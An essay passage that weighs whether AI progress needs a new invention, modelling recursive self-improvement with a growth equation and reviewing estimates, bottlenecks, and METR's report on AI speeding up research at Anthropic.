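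The index shows steady progress between the first two of these models, even though their scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by a factor of sixty. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 155.0 and Claude Opus 5 161.6. At 14 points a year, that gain should take a little under six months, and Anthropic released the models five and a half months apart.

Both pictures can be accurate, because steady gains in ability can produce sudden gains in a test score. In the statistical models behind such indexes, the chance that a system solves a task depends on how far its ability is above or below the task's difficulty:

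chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose every task on a test has a difficulty of 160, and a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, is 0.7. A system with an ability of 153 scores under 1%, one at 157 scores 11%, one at 163 scores 89%, and one at 167 scores over 99%. If ability grows by 14 points a year, the score goes from 11% to 89% in about five months. This is a threshold effect, like Hanson's plateau of tasks at almost the same height. If the difficulties ranged from 100 to 200, the score would rise gradually over several years.

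So the rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself show that anyone had a new idea. But it may not be purely a threshold effect, since companies may have worked specifically on this kind of task. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

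The index is also an imperfect measure. A forum essay, *General capability*, compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The points are equal only because the statistical model defines them that way. The essay adds that the tests partly depend on the AI models, since people write new tests with current models in mind. Neither graph follows the earlier rule of measuring what buyers cared about, because buyers don't pay for index points.

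### Whether current methods are enough

Several prominent researchers think a new approach is necessary. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, considers 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026.

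The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI laboratories are paying for simulated workplaces to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need this training because they can learn a new program on the job. Patel thinks that if laboratories were close to building a system that learned as people do, most of this training would soon be pointless. He is still very optimistic about AI in the long term.

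His argument shows that laboratories don't have such a learner yet, or don't expect one soon enough to wait for it, but not that they need one. A company might train a model in enough separate skills to do most office work, or AI research, even if the model never learns as efficiently as a person.

Progress on the index has not slowed since these doubts appeared. The record was 153 when Sutskever gave his interview, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for that model ten months later, a rise of about 17 points a year. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the stronger claim that current systems can't work out unfamiliar rules, but they don't show whether a system can keep learning for months in the same job. A transformer can use the information in its context during a session, but developers normally don't update its parameters afterwards, so most of what it worked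 out is lost unless someone saves it as notes.

People who expect current methods to be enough usually extend trends like these. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts a slowdown, but its median estimate is still only about three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about such extrapolation. If most past gains in efficiency came from using a few inventions on a larger scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow improvements in methods as well as growth in computation. The researchers think further progress may depend on fundamentally new designs, since small refinements have added so little. Patel and Han's results suggest otherwise, at least for data, where many refinements together added more than all the changes in design.

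Even if a new approach is necessary, it might not arrive suddenly. Critics of Byrnes expect early versions to be weak, and the transformer and reasoning models both fit that expectation fairly well. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models, and some researchers have found older designs more efficient at that scale. OpenAI's first reasoning models were less than two years ahead of the trend, whichever earlier rate is used to project it. About four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released a model that scored higher.

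However, a new method might start out weak only because nobody has tried it on a large enough scale. The transformer appeared when training runs were small, and its advantage grew over six years as the computation behind notable models rose several thousandfold. The inventors of a similar method today could use very large data centres straight away, but they might miss its value, because laboratories usually test ideas on small models first, where it may look no better than the old method. A laboratory that tried it at full size could get the whole advantage in a single training run. If the method were as good as Gundlach and colleagues think the transformer was by 2023, that advantage would equal about six years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

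## When a feedback loop can accelerate without a new idea

Suppose nobody finds another method as important as the transformer, and all further progress in AI comes from small improvements. Progress could still accelerate if AI systems made those improvements themselves, because each one would help them find the next. But improvements tend to get harder to find, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much progress a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself. Economists model this with a fairly simple equation.

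### The equation

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computation for the same performance. The left side is how fast A rises, R is research input, and c is a constant. φ measures how past progress affects later progress. It is higher if old discoveries help with new ones, and lower if researchers have already used up the easy ones. λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

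The condition for acceleration takes three steps:

1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of A is c × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ.
2. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1).
3. This rises with A if φ + λ is above 1. When φ is below 1, that is the same as saying that r = λ / (1 − φ) is above 1.

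For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then φ + λ is 1.1 and r is 1.2. The returns parameter r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so we can try to estimate it from years when people did the research.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on step 2. While people do the research, R doesn't depend on A, and progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

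Like Kremer's model of population, the equation has no term for a key invention, but it still requires a supply of ordinary ideas. In this section's title, "without a new idea" means only that no particular idea has to come first.

### Two series of doublings

Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1 − φ − λ). If φ + λ is 1.1, that factor is 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If φ + λ is 0.9, each takes about 7% more. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year in both cases:

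| | φ + λ = 1.1 | φ + λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
| Twenty-first doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for the next ten | 3.7 years | 27.9 years |

In the first case, every ten doublings take half as long as the ten before, so the total time can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.933), or about 14.9 years. According to the equation, software becomes infinitely efficient by then.

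Real software can't keep doubling in efficiency forever. Suppose a training run takes 10^27 arithmetic operations. After 90 doublings, the same result would have to take less than one operation, which is impossible. By then, according to the equation, each doubling would take about 17 hours and efficiency would still be eleven days from becoming infinite. Real returns would presumably fall long before that, since many programs have much less room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, so it can become at most twice as fast. The equation can therefore describe a period of acceleration but not how it ends.

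A feedback loop that accelerates and one that fizzles out look almost the same at first. After two doublings they differ by less than two months, and the one that fizzles out still improves software a thousandfold in 14 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A laboratory could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or make very rapid progress without passing it. The crossing doesn't have to happen at a particular level of ability.

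### Fermi's reactor and the coal mines

Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases two or three more, but many of them escape from the pile or are absorbed without splitting another atom. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. After a hundred generations, a thousand neutrons become about 366 if k is 0.99 and about 2,700 if k is 1.01.

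A bigger nuclear pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose as Fermi's team added layers. With the 57th layer, k could reach about 1.0006, and once the team pulled out the control rods, the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. It is hard to think of a cleaner threshold effect, since the last layer was much like the earlier ones, but adding layers worked only because physicists had already discovered fission.

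The comparison with AI isn't exact. When k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows by a constant percentage, so each doubling takes the same time. AI has been growing roughly like that for years. An r above 1 is a stronger requirement, because the growth rate itself then keeps rising.

Coal also had a feedback loop. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, miners could then dig more coal, and some of that coal fuelled the engines. The loop lasted for well over a century without running away. Mine owners also needed cylinders, skilled workers, money and customers, and extra coal did little to provide these. The engines' own fuel use wasn't the obstacle, since a colliery had no reason to run an engine that burned more coal than it helped miners raise.

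Suppose 10% more coal leads owners to build 2% more engines, and 10% more engines raise coal output by 3%. The strength of the loop is the product of these two responses, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. An initial gain of 10% in coal therefore leads to a further gain of 0.6%, then 0.04%, and the total never reaches 11%, so the feedback makes hardly any difference. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

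Fermi's pile had plenty of uranium and lacked only neutrons, which the reaction produced. Coal was only one of many things a steam engine's owner needed, and burning more of it didn't help anyone design a better engine. AI research is more like the reactor if laboratories mainly lack good researchers, and more like the steam engine if they mainly lack something else, such as chips.

Chips have their own feedback loop, because AI can help design them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, doubted that this loop would be fast. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times as efficient within 15 years, partly because semiconductor physics limits how little energy a chip can use. Their argument is a reason to expect a slow hardware loop, but it doesn't settle how much software could improve on existing chips.

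### Estimating r

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research input both tripled every year, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This puts AI exactly on the boundary, but only because of the estimates they chose. They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Anson Ho's best guess, a tenfold gain each year, makes r about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.5-fold gain for models at the largest scale, which makes r 0.83, and a 1.5-fold gain for small models, which makes it 0.37. Research input is uncertain too, because laboratories don't publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for their own work.

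Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the returns, arguing in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also estimate that software progress would speed up about eightfold as soon as AI systems could fully replace human researchers, with a range of twofold to 32-fold.

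From these figures and a guess about the ultimate limits of software, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, including gains from computation.

These results depend heavily on the initial speedup. Research that starts eight times as fast and then gradually slows could still fit three years of progress into one, so a very fast year doesn't require r to be above 1. But the speedup assumes that AI can already do all the research, and we can't tell from the equation whether present methods will get that far. If they won't, somebody has to find a breakthrough before the loop can close.

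### Experiments and the last human task

The most common objection to the basic model is that research needs more than researchers. AI laboratories test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Suppose a project takes 100 days of thinking and programming and 100 days of waiting for experiments. An AI system that does the first part a thousand times as fast finishes in 100.1 days, which isn't quite a twofold speedup. In general,

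speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k, now, is how much faster it does that part. If k is 1,000, speeding up 90% of the work makes the whole project about 10 times as fast, and speeding up 99% makes it 91 times as fast. Only at 100% does the speedup reach 1,000.

The economist Benjamin Jones has made a similar argument about the human part of research. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, if some tasks still need a person, adding far more AI labour without adding people brings smaller and smaller gains. One such task might be judging which questions are worth asking, a skill researchers call "taste".

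This is a good reason to expect partial automation to disappoint people, as the first electric motors disappointed factory owners, but a weaker reason to rule out an explosion. In the example, going from 99% to 100% automation multiplies the speed by eleven, more than going from 50% to 90% does. The last step could be small, or it could require a new way of learning that nobody has thought of. Someone who takes bottlenecks seriously therefore has a better reason to think a key invention is missing than someone who thinks every research task is equally easy to automate.

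How much the need for experiments slows AI research depends on whether thinking can replace computation. If it can't, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, and a million more AI researchers would be useless without more chips. If thinking can fully replace computation, extra researchers always help. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which case is closer to the truth from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computation, but Cunningham and colleagues call the pair's results inconclusive.

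Training time is another possible limit, since training a large model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think laboratories could get around both problems. For instance, a laboratory that doubles its software efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. It can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given quality.

These workarounds do less if methods have to be tested at full size. We have already seen that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme equation:

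capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computation used for training. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. AI researchers could keep discovering better methods and get no benefit from them until somebody built more data centres.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is close enough to mathematics for the same methods to work on both. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him pointing out that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop.

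But checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a new training method may take thousands of chips and several weeks. Patel's factor of 50 applies to the researcher's own work, not to the experiments. His comparison is more convincing for the parts of AI research that are quick to test, such as making code run faster.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI systems can generate unlimited practice in mathematics and programming, but for work in the real world they need either much more data or the ability to learn from less of it. It argues that learning from less data will probably require new paradigms. If so, quantitative growth alone could produce a superb programmer and still fall well short of a singularity.

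### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues have made perhaps the most careful attempt to measure the loop as it is now, with AI mostly helping human researchers. They multiply three numbers:

r × (growth in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of growth in A)

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computation don't grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

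They set r at 1 and the third number at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The second number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each point on the index must make research about 15% more productive, so that 4.5 points double research productivity.

To see how much a point has been worth, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Using this figure gives

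ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. The loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, it is the median answer in a survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller. If the gain was twofold, each point is worth about 4%, and the loop would have to be three and a half times as strong. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point. The loop would then already sustain itself, provided the fourfold figure is right.

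So I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap; the direction of change is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is worth more than it used to be, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If that continues, the product could pass 1 through ordinary improvement, much as k did when Fermi's team added layers.

Money could also help close the gap. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. In a fuller version of the model, the strengths of the software loop and the money loops add up, so together they could sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the others have to supply 0.44. Nobody has good estimates of the money loops' strengths, and these loops would be slower, since building a data centre takes longer than copying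 a program. Spending on AI also can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever.

Even a loop that starts above 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI helps to improve only one. Once that process costs practically nothing, the total cost has nearly halved, and improving the process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to verify, which may not be where gains matter most.

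### What the laboratories report

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only broad supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

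Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. A laboratory that gives AI a quarter of its tasks might speed up a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which tasks it hands over.

METR came closer to measuring the effect in a report published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, quotes their main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval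 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. If computation had produced half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, methods and data would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the present speedup, though it thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

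The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model felt, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company would be consistent if AI sped up only about 55% of the work that determines the pace of progress. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck argument is right.

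METR also gave reasons to think its figure is too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the report harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

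If METR is right, progress has already sped up at one laboratory, mostly because people there use AI as an assistant. That counts against the view that AI needs a new kind of system before it can speed up its own development. But AI tools could double the speed of research once, after which progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating again, so a doubled rate is not yet a feedback loop. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident of this either.

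Some forecasters have changed their minds considerably. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause, although he was one of the main defenders of gradual change in the earlier debate with Yudkowsky. His change of mind isn't separate evidence to the extent that he and others are reacting to the same report.

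### Naam's sceptical reading

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. His estimate is closer to Cunningham and colleagues' result than it looks. They also mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A 1.4-fold gain over 16 points is about 2% per point, and at that rate the loop would have to be about seven times as strong to sustain itself.

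Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours at the same success rate, based on programming tasks designed for testing.

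An automated researcher must complete many such tasks in a row. If each 15-minute step has an 86% chance of success and any failure ruins the project, the chance of completing an eight-hour day is less than 1%. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a good system notices many of its mistakes and tries again. The flat trend may also mislead, since people tend to give better models harder work, and a researcher may step in to save time when the model would have succeeded anyway. But Naam's figures come from real research, so they are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score.

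His September claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress was weaker. METR's report appeared two months later and included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who trusts its figures must reject that claim but can still accept his argument about autonomy, because staff also told METR that the gains came mainly from assistance.

Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence "without a major conceptual breakthrough". In terms of the equation, he expects r to stay below 1 unless someone discovers a way to make research returns grow instead of shrink.

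The feedback loop might produce the breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI researchers could be very good at improving measurable things, such as benchmark scores, and still be poor at finding ways for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. But they add that a system working on a narrow target might find such a method by accident. This isn't guaranteed. At DuPont, small changes made rayon cheaper, but nylon came from a separate research programme. However, a laboratory with a million tireless AI researchers could assign some of them to look for a new method directly.
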